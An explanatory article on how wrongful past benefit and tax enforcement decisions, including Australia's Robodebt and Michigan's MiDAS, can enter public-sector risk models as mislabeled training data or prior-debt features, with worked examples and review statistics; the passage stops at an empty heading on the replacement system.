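# Past Enforcement Errors as Training Labels in Public-Sector Models

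## How an administrative decision becomes a training label

Public agencies use statistical models to choose which benefit claims, tax returns and loan applications their staff should check. Many of these models are trained on the agency's past decisions about which claims to correct, which returns to adjust and who committed fraud. Some of those decisions were wrong. Does a model trained on them repeat the errors?

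A model can learn an agency's past enforcement errors, and how much it does so depends largely on whether the wrong decisions have something in common. A clerk's random mistakes tend to have little effect among thousands of sound decisions, but training looks for patterns, so it can pick up a mistake that the agency made repeatedly about the same kind of people. The decisions must first be turned into data, and much of what people knew about each case is lost in that step.

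A *determination* is an agency's formal finding about a person, for instance that they owe a debt, were overpaid or committed fraud. A *wrongful determination* is one that was factually false or had no lawful basis, even if it was never overturned.

### Supervised learning

Most of these models use supervised learning, which means they learn from past cases with recorded answers. The *features* of a case are the facts the model may use, such as income, age or the size of a deduction. The *label* is the recorded answer, which for a tax return might be "correct" or "incorrect". During *training*, an algorithm adjusts the weight of each feature until the model's output matches the labels as closely as possible. For a new return without a label, the model produces a *score*, an estimate of the probability that the return contains an error. Van der Linden explains in *Risicoprofilering via nieuwe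 technologieën*, a Dutch position paper on risk profiling, that the score rises the more a return resembles those that staff corrected in the past. As a result, two people who make an identical mistake can face different chances of a check.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a model of this kind on requests for Universal Credit advances, which are early payments to people waiting for their first month of benefit. The department paid 1.4 million advances in 2024/25. DWP's transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes the features as characteristics of the claim, the label as derived from "historic Advances outcome data", and the output as the probability that the advance is fraudulent. Staff decide on every request the model flags, without seeing the score.

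Developers judge a model with a *held-out test*, in which they keep some past cases out of training and compare the model's predictions for those cases with the labels. Helwegen, Louizos and Forré (2020), in *Improving Fair Predictions Using Variational Inference In Causal Models*, did this with the records of Dutch welfare recipients, using 85,274 people for training and 9,000 for the test. Three standard models each matched the recorded label in 68 or 69 percent of the test cases, on a sample balanced so that guessing would match 50 percent.

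A *false positive* is a flag on a case with nothing wrong in it. In testimony to the US Congress, *Fraud and Improper Payments*, Thomas (2026) warned that false positives can delay or deny payments to people entitled to them, and that incorrect labels in historical data can lead to false results. Thomas is chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress. A held-out test that uses ordinary agency labels will miss some false positives. If staff wrongly marked a claim as incorrect and the model flags it too, the test counts the flag as a success.

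### One claim, five steps

Anna, an invented claimant, works shifts in a café and receives a housing benefit that falls as her wages rise. Her employer pays February's wages late, so she receives two months' pay in March. The benefit rules count wages in the month a person earned them, and Anna reports both months correctly.

The agency compares claimants' reported income with employers' payroll figures. Anna's figures for March do not match, so the agency adds her claim to a list for checking. At this stage the agency has only a suspicion. PSFA's *Standard for fraud detection practitioners*, a British government standard for counter-fraud staff, warns that a detection result may indicate fraud, error, a false positive or legitimate activity.

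The selection also determines who will have a finding at all. A neighbour on a steady salary who hides a lodger's rent is never selected, so the agency learns nothing about that claim. Statisticians call the result *selective labels*, because answers exist only for the cases the agency chose to investigate. The usual remedy is to select some cases at random. DWP adds a random control group to the advances that its model flags. Based on what staff decided in both groups, it reports that the model is about three times as effective as random selection at identifying fraud risk. Dutch income tax and VAT models seem to have learned mainly from returns that staff checked as part of a sample, according to van der Linden. In Anna's case, the database will show that a check took place, but not what prompted it.

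Next the agency asks Anna for payslips within fourteen days. The letter goes to the flat she left in January, and she does not answer. A caseworker accurately enters "no response", but the entry would be the same for someone with something to hide.

Agencies have to classify such silence somehow, and the choice can change their estimates by large sums. Each year DWP estimates fraud and error by reviewing a random sample of claims, 13,043 of them in the latest round. When a claimant does not supply the evidence and the claim ends, reviewers assume fraud, according to DWP's *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026). They check the case again after four months. Until recently, DWP restored payments to returning Universal Credit claimants without further checks, so reviewers had no grounds for removing the assumed fraud. The department now asks these claimants for the missing evidence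 and removes the assumed fraud if they provide it. This change reduced the 2024/25 fraud estimate by £130 million. These are statistical categories, not legal findings, but they show how much recorded "fraud" can rest on missing evidence.

Without payslips, Anna's caseworker counts the double wages as her March income, calculates an overpayment of €640 and issues a determination requiring her to repay it. The determination is wrongful because she received exactly what the law allowed. She receives a letter stating that she "failed to declare income". That wording could describe a forgetful claimant or a dishonest one, and the caseworker may never have decided which she was.

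To close the check, the caseworker must choose "correct" or "incorrect" from a menu. The calculation and reasoning are recorded only in a scanned letter. A menu with more options would help, but categories also change over time. After 2014/15, DWP changed how its reviewers sorted some errors between claimant error and fraud. Recorded fraud rose and claimant error fell, and the department thinks the new sorting was the main reason. A model trained on records from before and after such a change would learn from two different definitions of the same label.

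Two years later, an analyst builds a training set. One line of code turns "incorrect" into 1 and everything else into 0, which can cover many different cases. Helwegen and colleagues gave a 1 to anyone who had received a municipality's demand to repay unlawful welfare and a 0 to everybody else, including people whose true status nobody knew. They acknowledge that some of the zeros should be ones. Because a finding stops a person's benefit and so changes their recorded income, a model could "predict" the finding from its own consequences. To prevent this, they took the features from before January 2015 and counted only later findings.

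Anna learned of the debt when the agency began deducting it from her benefit. She appealed and won. The ruling went to the appeals unit and the finance department cancelled the debt, but nobody updated the outcome field of the check, which had closed long before. The analyst's query reads that field, so Anna's case enters the training set as a 1.

If she had not appealed, the analyst would have no ruling to find. Steging and Zbiegień (2025), in *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*, argue that the outcome of a case nobody appealed is indeterminate, because no one can know whether a higher body would have decided it differently. They tested the consequences on fair-trial cases at the European Court of Human Rights. A Chamber of seven judges hears most cases first, and a few go on to a Grand Chamber of seventeen, whose decisions the researchers treated as correct. They trained models on the same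 material, handling the Chamber's decisions in nine different ways. The table gives results for two of these, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect.

| What the model learned from | Score on later Chamber cases | Score on later Grand Chamber cases |
|---|---|---|
| Chamber decisions, taken at face value | 14 | −5 |
| Grand Chamber decisions only, weighted to resemble the Chamber's caseload | 1 | 23 |

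The Grand Chamber test had only 34 cases and the results varied widely between training runs, so the exact figures are not very reliable. The direction of the results is what we would expect if each model had learned to predict the decisions of the body that supplied its training labels. Someone who tested the first model only against other Chamber decisions would have found it modestly useful and had no reason to test it further.

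### Four meanings of "incorrect"

The word in Anna's outcome field could stand for at least four different findings.

The label may mean that the person was overpaid, which leaves open whose fault that was. DWP keeps a separate category, official error, for wrong payments caused by the department's own delay, inaction or mistaken assessment. In the United States, GAO lists an even milder category, "technically improper" payments, where the right person got the right amount but the agency broke a procedural rule in paying it.

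The label may mean that the claimant made a mistake. In the British statistics, this covers inaccurate or incomplete information, or an unreported change, where there is no evidence or suspicion of fraudulent intent. DWP may still impose a £50 civil penalty if the claimant was negligent or had no reasonable excuse.

The decision may mean that the person did not reply, in which case the agency has established nothing about entitlement. Thomas notes that US law still requires agencies to count a payment in their improper-payment estimates when they lack the documents to tell whether it was proper.

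The label may instead mean fraud, which requires intent, and the standard of proof varies with the purpose of the record. Thomas holds that courts or another adjudicative process should determine whether an act is fraudulent. A suspicion of intent is enough for a case to count as fraud in the British statistics. An administrative penalty falls between these standards. DWP offers it as an alternative to prosecution when investigators believe there is a realistic prospect of conviction. Someone who accepts the penalty has not been before a court, and might accept it to avoid going to one.

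Recording these findings in one field changes what a model predicts. Suppose an agency has 1,000 claimants who moved house in the past year and 1,000 who did not, and 20 people in each group commit fraud. The agency's letters fail to reach 100 honest movers and 10 honest claimants in the other group. It marks these people "incorrect" because they did not reply, and gives the fraudsters the same mark. The field now marks 120 movers and 30 of the others. A model that learns this well will score movers at 12 percent and the rest at 3 percent, although fraud is equally common in both groups. The score predicts the field accurately and misleads only when someone reads it as the risk of fraud, which a caseworker with a list headed "high risk" is quite likely to do.

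*Bridging the gap*, a review of machine learning in the public sector by Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues, describes the general problem that recorded labels often capture an institution's response rather than the underlying outcome. It uses Y for the true outcome and Ỹ for the recorded one. A model trained on Anna's field estimates P(Ỹ = 1 | x), the chance that a claim with features x is marked as fraud. The agency may want P(Y = 1 | x), the chance that the claimant committed fraud. More data will not close the gap, because each new case has the same kind of label.

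In the Dutch welfare experiment, Helwegen and colleagues say that some people without a right to benefit applied without knowing this, while others consciously committed fraud. Both groups are labelled 1, and the paper refers to everyone with that label as "convicted".

Outsiders cannot tell what a label of 1 means in the British advances model because DWP withholds the description of the training data under a freedom of information exemption. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*, a trade press account of an audit report, reports that the model was trained on historical claimant data and fraud referrals. A referral is a suspicion, so it matters whether the label records the referral or what staff concluded after looking into it.

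### Three routes into a new system

An old error can enter a new system as a training label, as happened with Anna's claim. Her label of 1 shifts the model's weights very slightly, and the change affects other people, specifically shift workers with uneven pay who have recently moved. One such row has little effect, but several thousand produced by the same payroll comparison could have a large one.

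The error can also enter the model as an input. Perhaps the finance department cancelled Anna's debt but left the entry in a table of past debts, and the next model uses "previous benefit debt" as a feature. The old debt then raises her score each time she claims, even if every label in the training set is right. Such inputs are realistic, since Helwegen and colleagues drew on debt and police registrations and mention earlier observations of the outcome as a possible variable. Deleting Anna's row from the training set would not fix this, because the agency would still feed the old debt into the model when it scored her next claim.

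A person can also carry the error into a hand-written rule. For example, an investigator who has seen many cases like Anna's marked "incorrect" may write a rule to check every hospitality worker whose pay doubles from one month to the next. There is no training set to inspect, and the belief behind the rule may persist after everyone who remembers its origin has left. Hand-written rules can still work well. Thomas credits a rules-based screening tool, explicitly "not using AI", with finding $4.7 billion in US pandemic loans that went to ineligible recipients or that borrowers used for unauthorized purposes.

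The best-known benefit scandals include systems that followed written rules and systems that learned from data. Robodebt, the Australian scheme that calculated welfare debts by averaging people's income over the year, followed written rules. So did MiDAS, the Michigan unemployment insurance system that recorded mismatches and missed replies as fraud. Neither was trained on past cases, but both produced wrongful determinations in bulk. If an agency later trained a model on those records, the errors would enter it as labels, as prior debts, or as both. The Dutch benefits model was trained on its own agency's corrections. Van der Linden points out that a statistical calculation produced its weight for the variable "Dutch national, yes or no".

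## Robodebt: one wrong calculation applied to hundreds of thousands of people

Robodebt was an Australian programme for recovering overpaid welfare, but many of the people it charged had received the right amount. The Department of Human Services, now Services Australia, ran it from July 2015 to November 2019. Services Australia lists four successive versions under different names, starting with a pilot in early 2015. All four used the same faulty calculation, which left about 433,000 people with recorded debts that had no proper legal basis.

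### How averaging created debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, so someone who works in March and has no income in April can receive the full benefit in April. Recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, but the tax office held only the totals that employers declared for a year or a period of employment. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), a Federal Court judgment, describes how the department compared the two using *income averaging*. The department divided the employer's total evenly between fortnights and assumed that the person had earned that amount in each one.

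In a simplified example, Ben, an invented claimant, earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and then loses his job. He spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit and correctly reports that he has no earnings. The tax office records his income for the year as A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the department calculates that it overpaid him by 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$450 each fortnight. Over 13 fortnights that makes a debt of A$5,850, although Ben owes nothing.

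The table compares Ben with two other invented people who earned A$26,000 in the same year and were on benefit for the same 13 fortnights.

| Claimant | Actual earnings per fortnight on benefit | Reported earnings | Debt from averaging | True debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben, who lost his job | A$0 | A$0 | A$5,850 | A$0 |
| Carla, who worked all year and hid it | A$1,000 | A$0 | A$5,850 | A$5,850 |
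| Dev, who worked all year and reported it | A$1,000 | A$1,000 | A$0 | A$0 |

Averaging works for Carla and Dev because their pay never changed. It fails for Ben because he claimed benefit when he was earning less than usual, which is when most people need it. Averaging can also miss part of a debt, as it would have if Carla had earned all her money during her 13 fortnights on benefit.

Ben and Carla have the same tax total, reported earnings and debt, so only further evidence, such as payslips, could distinguish their cases. An accurate leaving date from Ben's employer would have helped, because the department often averaged earnings over the employment period the employer gave. That period was not always right, according to the royal commission, a public inquiry that later investigated the scheme. *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, from the advocacy group Self Employed Australia,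 reproduces the commission's statement on this and other passages from its report.

The department had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt. It reviewed about 20,000 mismatches a year, and its officers examined the file and could require information from employers before deciding whether a debt existed. Robodebt was meant to cover 866,857 mismatches from three financial years, with as little staff involvement as possible. The department expected recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier that they had no reason to keep. The commission found that the pilot should have alarmed officials, because its results implied that 60 percent of the planned cases would end in debts that were probably inaccurate.

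### Deanna Amato's debt

The Commonwealth of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019), filed in a test case against the government, shows how one of these debts arose. Deanna Amato worked for a café and received a student benefit for about three months in 2012. Five years later, the department obtained a figure for her total pay from her employer for the financial year, A$24,811.

To choose whom to contact at this stage of the scheme, the department multiplied a person's yearly earnings by the share of the year they had spent on benefit, then compared the result with the earnings they had reported. Ben would fail this test too, because his expected earnings would be A$13,000 and he had reported nothing. Averaging therefore affected both who was reviewed and how much they supposedly owed.

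The department wrote to an address that Amato had left in 2014. She no longer received benefits and had no duty to tell the department she had moved. An officer phoned twice, got no answer and applied the formula. Dividing A$24,811 by 366 days gives A$67.79 a day, or A$949.05 a fortnight. The officer replaced the earnings she had reported with this figure, which produced a debt of A$2,924.28, and added a penalty of A$291.10.

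Officers had to check the file for an explanation first. But their instructions let them rely on the earnings a person had reported at the time only if they could verify them by talking to that person. Nobody had reached Amato, so officers could not rely on her reports.

In September 2018 the government took Amato's entire tax refund of A$1,709.87. She learned of the debt from her accountant the following January and phoned the department. An officer carried out a quality check, noticed that the calculation started a fortnight too early, and reduced the debt to A$2,504.42, but did not question the averaging. Amato agreed to a payment plan in April 2019 and went to court in June.

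In July the department finally asked her employer and her bank for records, and received both within two weeks. The records showed that it had overpaid her by A$1.48 in one fortnight and underpaid her by A$482.83 in another. The department cancelled the original debt, waived the A$1.48 and returned her money. On 27 November 2019 the Federal Court declared, with the government's consent, that the debt was invalid. According to the orders, quoted in The Canberra Times, the decision-maker had "no probative material" to support the assumption that she earned the same amount every fortnight.

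### The class action and the inquiries

A class action, *Prygodicz*, extended the challenge to about 648,000 people. Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 of them and had recovered about A$751 million from 381,000. About 202,000 others had debts that the department had calculated, or later recalculated, largely from payslips, bank statements and other information they supplied. Murphy considered their claims weak. The remaining 13,000 had paid more than the department found they owed when it recalculated their debts from better evidence.

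In June 2021 Murphy approved a settlement of A$112 million and declared debts invalid if they relied solely on averaged tax data, with no evidence that the person had earned a steady income. The declaration concerns the legal basis of the debts and does not establish that everyone affected had received the right amount in benefits. The government maintained that some people owed money, including four of the six lead applicants.

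By the end of May 2017, the tribunal that hears benefit appeals had already issued about 29 decisions rejecting averaging. The government did not appeal to a court to settle the question, and it kept using the method for everyone else.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) published its report in July, with 57 recommendations. It described the scheme as "neither fair nor legal", and Prime Minister Albanese quoted that passage the same day in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Government lawyers had warned in late 2014 that averaging might conflict with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and included a false statement that the way officials assessed income would not change.

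The commission also made thousands of documents public, and some supported the more serious claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to the possibility. This led to a second settlement in September 2025, worth up to A$548.5 million on top of the first. Beach (2026) approved it in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* on 23 June 2026. Up to A$475 million is for compensation and the rest for legal and administrative costs. Because the parties settled, no court has tried the claim about what officials knew.

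About 125,000 people have registered for compensation, according to SBS. Those who lost money to an averaged debt can take a fixed A$1,750 without providing evidence or ask for an individual assessment. Payments are likely to continue until July 2028. The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The budget package that introduced the scheme was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

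Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* reports that the royal commission referred six people to Australia's federal National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC): five officials and Scott Morrison, who was social services minister when Cabinet approved the scheme and later became prime minister. In March 2026, the NACC's *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* announced that two of the officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled another department during preparation of the Cabinet submission, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during a 2017 investigation. The NACC cleared the other four, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct. It did not refer anyone for prosecution because, according to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, there was too little admissible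 evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

### What happened to the records

In November 2019 the department told staff in an internal email to stop raising debts from averaged earnings alone. It also said it would review past debts, starting with those of people who had never been in contact with it, as Pro Bono Australia reported. From July 2020 the government refunded what people had paid towards averaged debts and reduced unpaid ones to zero. By March 2021 it had withdrawn the debts of 50,518 of the roughly 52,000 people who had paid nothing.

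As in Anna's case, cancelling a debt does not necessarily correct the recorded finding. Murphy accepted that the agency's customer records were not categorised by the distinctions that mattered in the class action, such as whether a debt was based on averaging or on payslips. Staff had to check records by hand to find out, which was slow and expensive.

The settlements required the government to do this work. In 2021 it had to sort the class members into categories, and an accounting firm had to verify the results. Under the new settlement it must give category data to the law firm distributing the compensation. This information would be very useful to an analyst who wanted to keep averaged debts out of a training set. The analyst might still need to check the individual debts, because the new scheme places anyone who fits several categories in the one that pays the most, and that category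 may not describe all of the person's debts.

Cancelled debts can also stay on file. Under the instructions in force in 2018, officers had to look up any past debts "raised or waived" for the person under review. This was useful because it could reveal that the department had already charged the person for the same period. If the debts cancelled in 2020 remain visible in the same way, a data extract could include them as ordinary past debts.

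### Robodebt records as training labels

The question of what a model would learn from Robodebt's records is hypothetical, and does not imply that any agency has trained one on them. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the royal commission warned that future programmes using more complex AI could be even more disastrous, partly because it would be harder to see where they had failed.

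Suppose an analyst labels each reviewed person 1 if the department raised a debt and 0 if it did not. The wrong labels would be consistent, because the formula always gives the same result for the same figures. A model given people's yearly income, employment dates and reported earnings could learn to imitate the formula, and a held-out test would not expose the problem. The model also could not distinguish Ben from Carla, because their features and labels are identical.

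The errors would also fall mainly on people with irregular work. Murphy thought it should have been obvious that many benefit recipients have casual, part-time or intermittent jobs. A model might therefore treat signs of such work, such as several employers in one year, as evidence of debt.

Many of the labels, like Anna's, would depend on whether people replied. If two people had the same earnings, the one who found their old payslips could receive a 0, while the one who had lost them would receive a 1. The department started its review with people who had never been in contact, the group where such errors were most likely.

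The royal commission pointed out that the department could lawfully charge a penalty only if the person had failed to report a change in income. Internal legal advice seems to have assumed that anyone with an averaged debt had failed to report one. An analyst who treated a penalty as a sign of misconduct would add a further error by relying on that assumption, even for people who had reported their income correctly.

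The reliable way to correct the training set is to reassess all 433,000 averaged debts from payslips or bank records, as the department eventually did for Amato. Changing them all to 0 would remove the false debts, but it would also erase any real ones, since some of these people may have been overpaid.

Even then, the label would depend on which field the analyst used. Amato's original debt would give her a 1, and her current balance would give her a 0. Her payment plan might look like an admission that she owed the money, although she did not. The final review, based on her actual earnings, found an overpayment of A$1.48. A field that recorded only whether the department had ever overpaid her would therefore give her a 1, even though the department had underpaid her by about A$485 over the whole period.

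## MiDAS: mismatches and missed replies recorded as fraud

Under Robodebt, the Australian government told people that they owed money, but the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency went further and recorded tens of thousands of people as having deliberately deceived it. In October 2013 it began running the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which could detect a discrepancy, decide that it was fraud and start collecting the money without staff involvement. The agency switched off the automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 and later reversed about 70 percent of the fraud findings that nobody had appealed.

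### From mismatch to seized wages

MiDAS followed *logic trees*, chains of fixed questions that lead to a decision. The agency wrote the trees, and a software company, Fast Enterprises, turned them into code. Five former claimants sued over the results, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the process in detail in a 2020 ruling in their case, *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*.

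A case began when MiDAS detected a discrepancy between the wages an employer had paid and the benefits someone had claimed. Staff could also open a case, for example when a former employer objected that the claimant had resigned. MiDAS then generated a questionnaire. Claimants who had chosen electronic correspondence received an email telling them to check their online account, and had 10 days to answer. The others received the questionnaire by post and had 14 days.

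If no answer arrived in time, the logic trees required a finding that the claimant had intentionally misrepresented or concealed information. Certain multiple-choice answers also led to a finding of fraud, even if the claimant indicated that she had not given false information on purpose.

MiDAS usually issued its findings at night. The claimant received a notice explaining the supposed overpayment, a second with the same title and form number stating that she had misled the agency, and a list of what she owed, which included the benefits and a penalty of two to four times that amount. In 2011 the state fund that received these penalties and interest held a little over $3 million. By late 2016 it held about $155 million, according to Michigan Public's *State review*.

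Claimants had 30 days to appeal, but many learned of the finding only after the deadline, and the agency did not tell them in its notices that it could accept a late appeal for good cause. MiDAS then sent a demand for payment with interest. If claimants did not pay, it intercepted their state and federal tax refunds, and if those did not cover the debt, the agency took part of their wages. The agency collected $5,983.71 in this way from Kristen Mendyk, one of the five plaintiffs, after sending its questionnaire and three fraud findings to an address where she no longer lived.

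### How a discrepancy became a finding about intent

MiDAS was not programmed to determine whether someone meant to mislead the agency. Its findings of intent came from how the agency chose to treat missed replies and design its form.

CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm, had advised the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination" because it seemed too punitive. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, CSG suggested removing some of the answers that led to a finding of no fraud, such as those about whether the overpayment was a mistake. CSG also recommended stating clearly that the form concerned fraud and listing the possible penalties, but the agency's new form did neither. Unlike the old form, it gave no facts about the allegation and did not warn that failing to reply would lead to a finding of fraud.

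Patti Jo Cahoo stopped collecting benefits in June 2013. Her former employer claimed that she had resigned, and in May 2014 the agency posted a questionnaire to her online account. She did not respond. A year later the agency found that she had committed fraud and charged her $7,095 plus a $28,380 penalty. She admitted that she had sometimes deleted the agency's emails because she was no longer seeking benefits, so her failure to respond is not evidence of why she left her job.

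Some claimants were even harder to reach. *Automated Stategraft*, a case study by Kohl, a law professor who has represented claimants, reports that MiDAS issued findings on claims from as far back as 2007. Some of the accused had not dealt with the agency for six years or more.

The agency also created some of the discrepancies itself by spreading wages reported for a whole quarter evenly over the weeks, much as the Australian government had done with fortnights. This averaging could produce a false debt, which the agency could then record as fraud if the claimant did not reply. Khadija Cole received a notice stating that she had earned $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks. She did not answer the questionnaire, which she says she never received. The agency charged her $4,706 for those weeks and added a penalty of $18,824.

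Incomplete data may have added to the errors. *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a Detroit Free Press report reprinted by Government Technology, describes a data import problem that often left MiDAS without all the information it needed.

As with Anna's claim, labels taken from these findings would partly reflect whether the agency had reached the claimant. A model trained on them could learn to associate fraud with a preference for email or a claim that ended years ago, as well as with a recent move.

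### Why the published error rates differ

News reports often give MiDAS an error rate of 93 percent. That figure comes from the agency's first review, which covered fewer than half of the 53,633 cases MiDAS had flagged. The agency looked at 22,427 automated findings and reversed 20,965 of them. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* reported this result along with a call to review the remaining cases.

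The agency then turned to about 28,000 cases with some staff involvement. By May 2017 it had reviewed roughly half of these and reversed 47.5 percent, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). That August, the agency published the final figures, which cover 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed, in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The announcement gives the reversals only as percentages, so the approximate numbers in the table are calculated from those.

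| Cases reviewed | Number reviewed | Reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated, first review (2016) | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| Some staff involvement, by May 2017 | 14,454 | 6,872 | 47.5% |
| Automated, final count (August 2017) | 40,195 | about 34,200 | 85% |
| Referred to an investigator, final count | 22,589 | about 9,900 | 44% |
| All unappealed cases, final count | 62,784 | about 44,100 | about 70% |

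The final count probably includes the cases from the first review. If so, the agency reversed about 74 percent of the other 17,768 automated findings, which brought the overall rate down to 85 percent. The announcement does not explain why the rate was lower for these cases. The agency may also have changed how it sorted cases, since the group with human involvement shrank from about 28,000 to 22,589. A case that an employee opened and MiDAS decided could reasonably belong in either group.

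Later accounts sometimes combine figures from different reviews. Kohl writes that MiDAS issued over 60,000 findings with a 93 percent error rate, which would mean about 56,000 errors instead of 44,000. Both Kohl and Carr, in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, say that 40,000 people were wrongly accused. In May 2017, however, the agency used that number for everyone whose case was under review, including people whose fraud findings it later upheld. The 40,195 in the final count refers to automated cases, and one person could have several.

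The state auditor found that only 8 percent of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among appeals may not apply to people who didn't appeal.

### What a reversal meant

A reversed fraud finding does not necessarily mean that the person had received the right amount. The agency gave these reasons for the 6,872 reversals it had made by May 2017:

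- In 72 percent, it had averaged wages over a whole quarter, a practice that the US Department of Labor later disallowed for this purpose.
- In 15 percent, it had reached the claimant and obtained new information.
- In 7.5 percent, information had arrived after the original decision and was already on file.
- In 5 percent, it had not overpaid the person at all.
- In the remaining 0.5 percent, the state's hearing system had sent the case back.

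The agency reversed the averaged cases unless the employer supplied weekly wages, and employers often did not. It therefore reversed many cases for lack of evidence. Some of the people in those cases may have been working while they claimed benefits, like Carla in the Australian example, and others may have owed nothing, like Ben.

In August the agency said that most people whose findings it reversed had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. This claim is hard to reconcile with the May figures. Without weekly wages, the agency could not have known whether it had overpaid someone whose wages it had averaged.

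An analyst could therefore use the reversals to remove false fraud labels, but not to label the payments as correct.

The findings that the agency upheld may also be wrong. In the May figures, 15 percent of the reversals came from contact with claimants, so people the agency still could not find had less chance of clearing their names. When the agency reconsidered Mendyk's case in 2016, its letter came back as undeliverable.

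### Findings with human involvement

The agency reversed 44 percent of the findings that had gone to an investigator, compared with 85 percent of the automated ones. An analyst who kept only the investigated findings would remove most of the errors, but the agency later reversed about 9,900 of the 22,589 findings that would remain labeled as fraud. The analyst would also discard about 6,000 automated findings that the agency upheld.

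The figures do not show that the investigators prevented errors. The cases referred to them may have been more likely to involve fraud to begin with. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, staff also applied the same logic trees as MiDAS, so a missed reply led to a finding of fraud whether a person or the computer made the decision.

Michelle Davison's file has employees' names beside every relevant entry except one. The agency sent her questionnaire to an address she believes she had already left, and a later notice to the same address came back as undeliverable. She phoned in December 2014 with her new address, but the agency did not resend the questionnaire and issued another fraud finding the following month. Davison won a late appeal in 2017.

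In other cases, employees did little more than enter data. Hyon Pak answered three questionnaires by hand in 2012 and ignored two more because he thought they were duplicates. Two years later, an employee typed his old answers into MiDAS and opened fraud cases against him. About four hours later, MiDAS automatically issued decisions and closed the cases. The agency eventually reversed these findings as well.

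MiDAS kept some record of who had acted. Beside each stage of a case, it showed an employee's name, or the word "batch" if the computer had completed that stage. This is a basic form of *label provenance*, the record of how a label came about. Mendyk's file showed that an employee had opened the cases and that the computer had decided and closed them within seconds, outside office hours. An agency witness nevertheless attributed the findings to an examiner.

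An analyst could use this field to separate the two kinds of decision, but not to tell whether an employee had considered any evidence or had the authority to disagree. CSG had recommended that an examiner review each of the computer's proposed decisions but need a manager's approval to disagree. Under such a rule, a "reviewed by" field would contain a name in every case, and agreeing would always take less work than disagreeing.

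### The lawsuits and what they left on file

The review of old findings resulted in large part from *Zynda v. Arwood*, a federal lawsuit against agency officials. In the settlement, the state agreed to suspend collection and reconsider fraud findings from the period when decisions were automatic. Michigan later passed a law prohibiting fraud findings based solely on a discrepancy identified by a computer. In August 2017 the agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

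Another group of claimants sought compensation for the harm the accusations had caused. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that people could claim money from the state for violations of their constitutional rights. The vote was 4–3, according to the Associated Press' *State can be sued over fraud accusations* (2022). Carr reports that the case ended in January 2024 with a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people.

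The *Cahoo* plaintiffs were less successful. The trial court refused to let them represent a wider group, and in 2023 a federal appeals court ruled in favour of the agency's supervisors. According to Justia's summary of the decision, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the plaintiffs had not shown that the procedures violated clearly established law. This ruling concerned the officials' liability, so it is not evidence that the fraud findings were accurate.

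Litigation also left some misleading entries behind. Mendyk and Cole both filed for bankruptcy and in 2017 signed court-approved agreements admitting fraud. Mendyk accepted that she had reported her wages incorrectly but maintained that it was a mistake. Her agreement required her to pay $6,793.70, while the agency had billed her more than $32,000 in 2014. An analyst would probably still treat such an admission as excellent evidence of fraud.

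The status "final" is no more reliable. Kohl wrote in 2024 that the agency still considered a finding final if the claimant had not appealed within 30 days, even if the notice never arrived, and that it was still taking money from some of these people. A training set restricted to final decisions would include their cases and might exclude those of people who were able to contest the accusation.

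### The separate prediction tool

Michigan also bought software that did use statistical prediction. In December 2012 it contracted with SAS, an analytics company, for an Enterprise Fraud Detection System covering unemployment benefits and food assistance. Route Fifty's *Michigan turns to analytics to stop fraud, waste and abuse* (2013) reported that the state wanted to identify improper claims before paying them.

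*Change Notice Number 13 to Contract Number 071B3200061* (Michigan Department of Technology, Management and Budget, 2017) reproduces the original contract, in which SAS said that it would configure the predictive models using the state's data. This could mean that SAS trained the models on past fraud findings, or only that it adjusted them to Michigan's claims.

The contract is clearer about using past findings as inputs. The system had to identify claimants with "a prior history of fraud detection" and score the associated risk. The contract also lists "prior detection" as an example criterion for checking new and continuing claims. SAS had to pass the scores to MiDAS, which would place each case in a work queue by priority. Like Anna's cancelled debt, a false finding could therefore affect a person's next claim.

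The unemployment part of the system arrived late. Its one-year warranty ended on 30 December 2016, which suggests that the state accepted it around the end of 2015. By then the automatic fraud findings had stopped, but tens of thousands of them were on file. The agency did not finish reviewing them until August 2017. If the state implemented the requirement as written, someone with a false finding from 2014 could have received a higher risk score when they next lost a job. It is unclear whether this happened to anyone.

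### The replacement system

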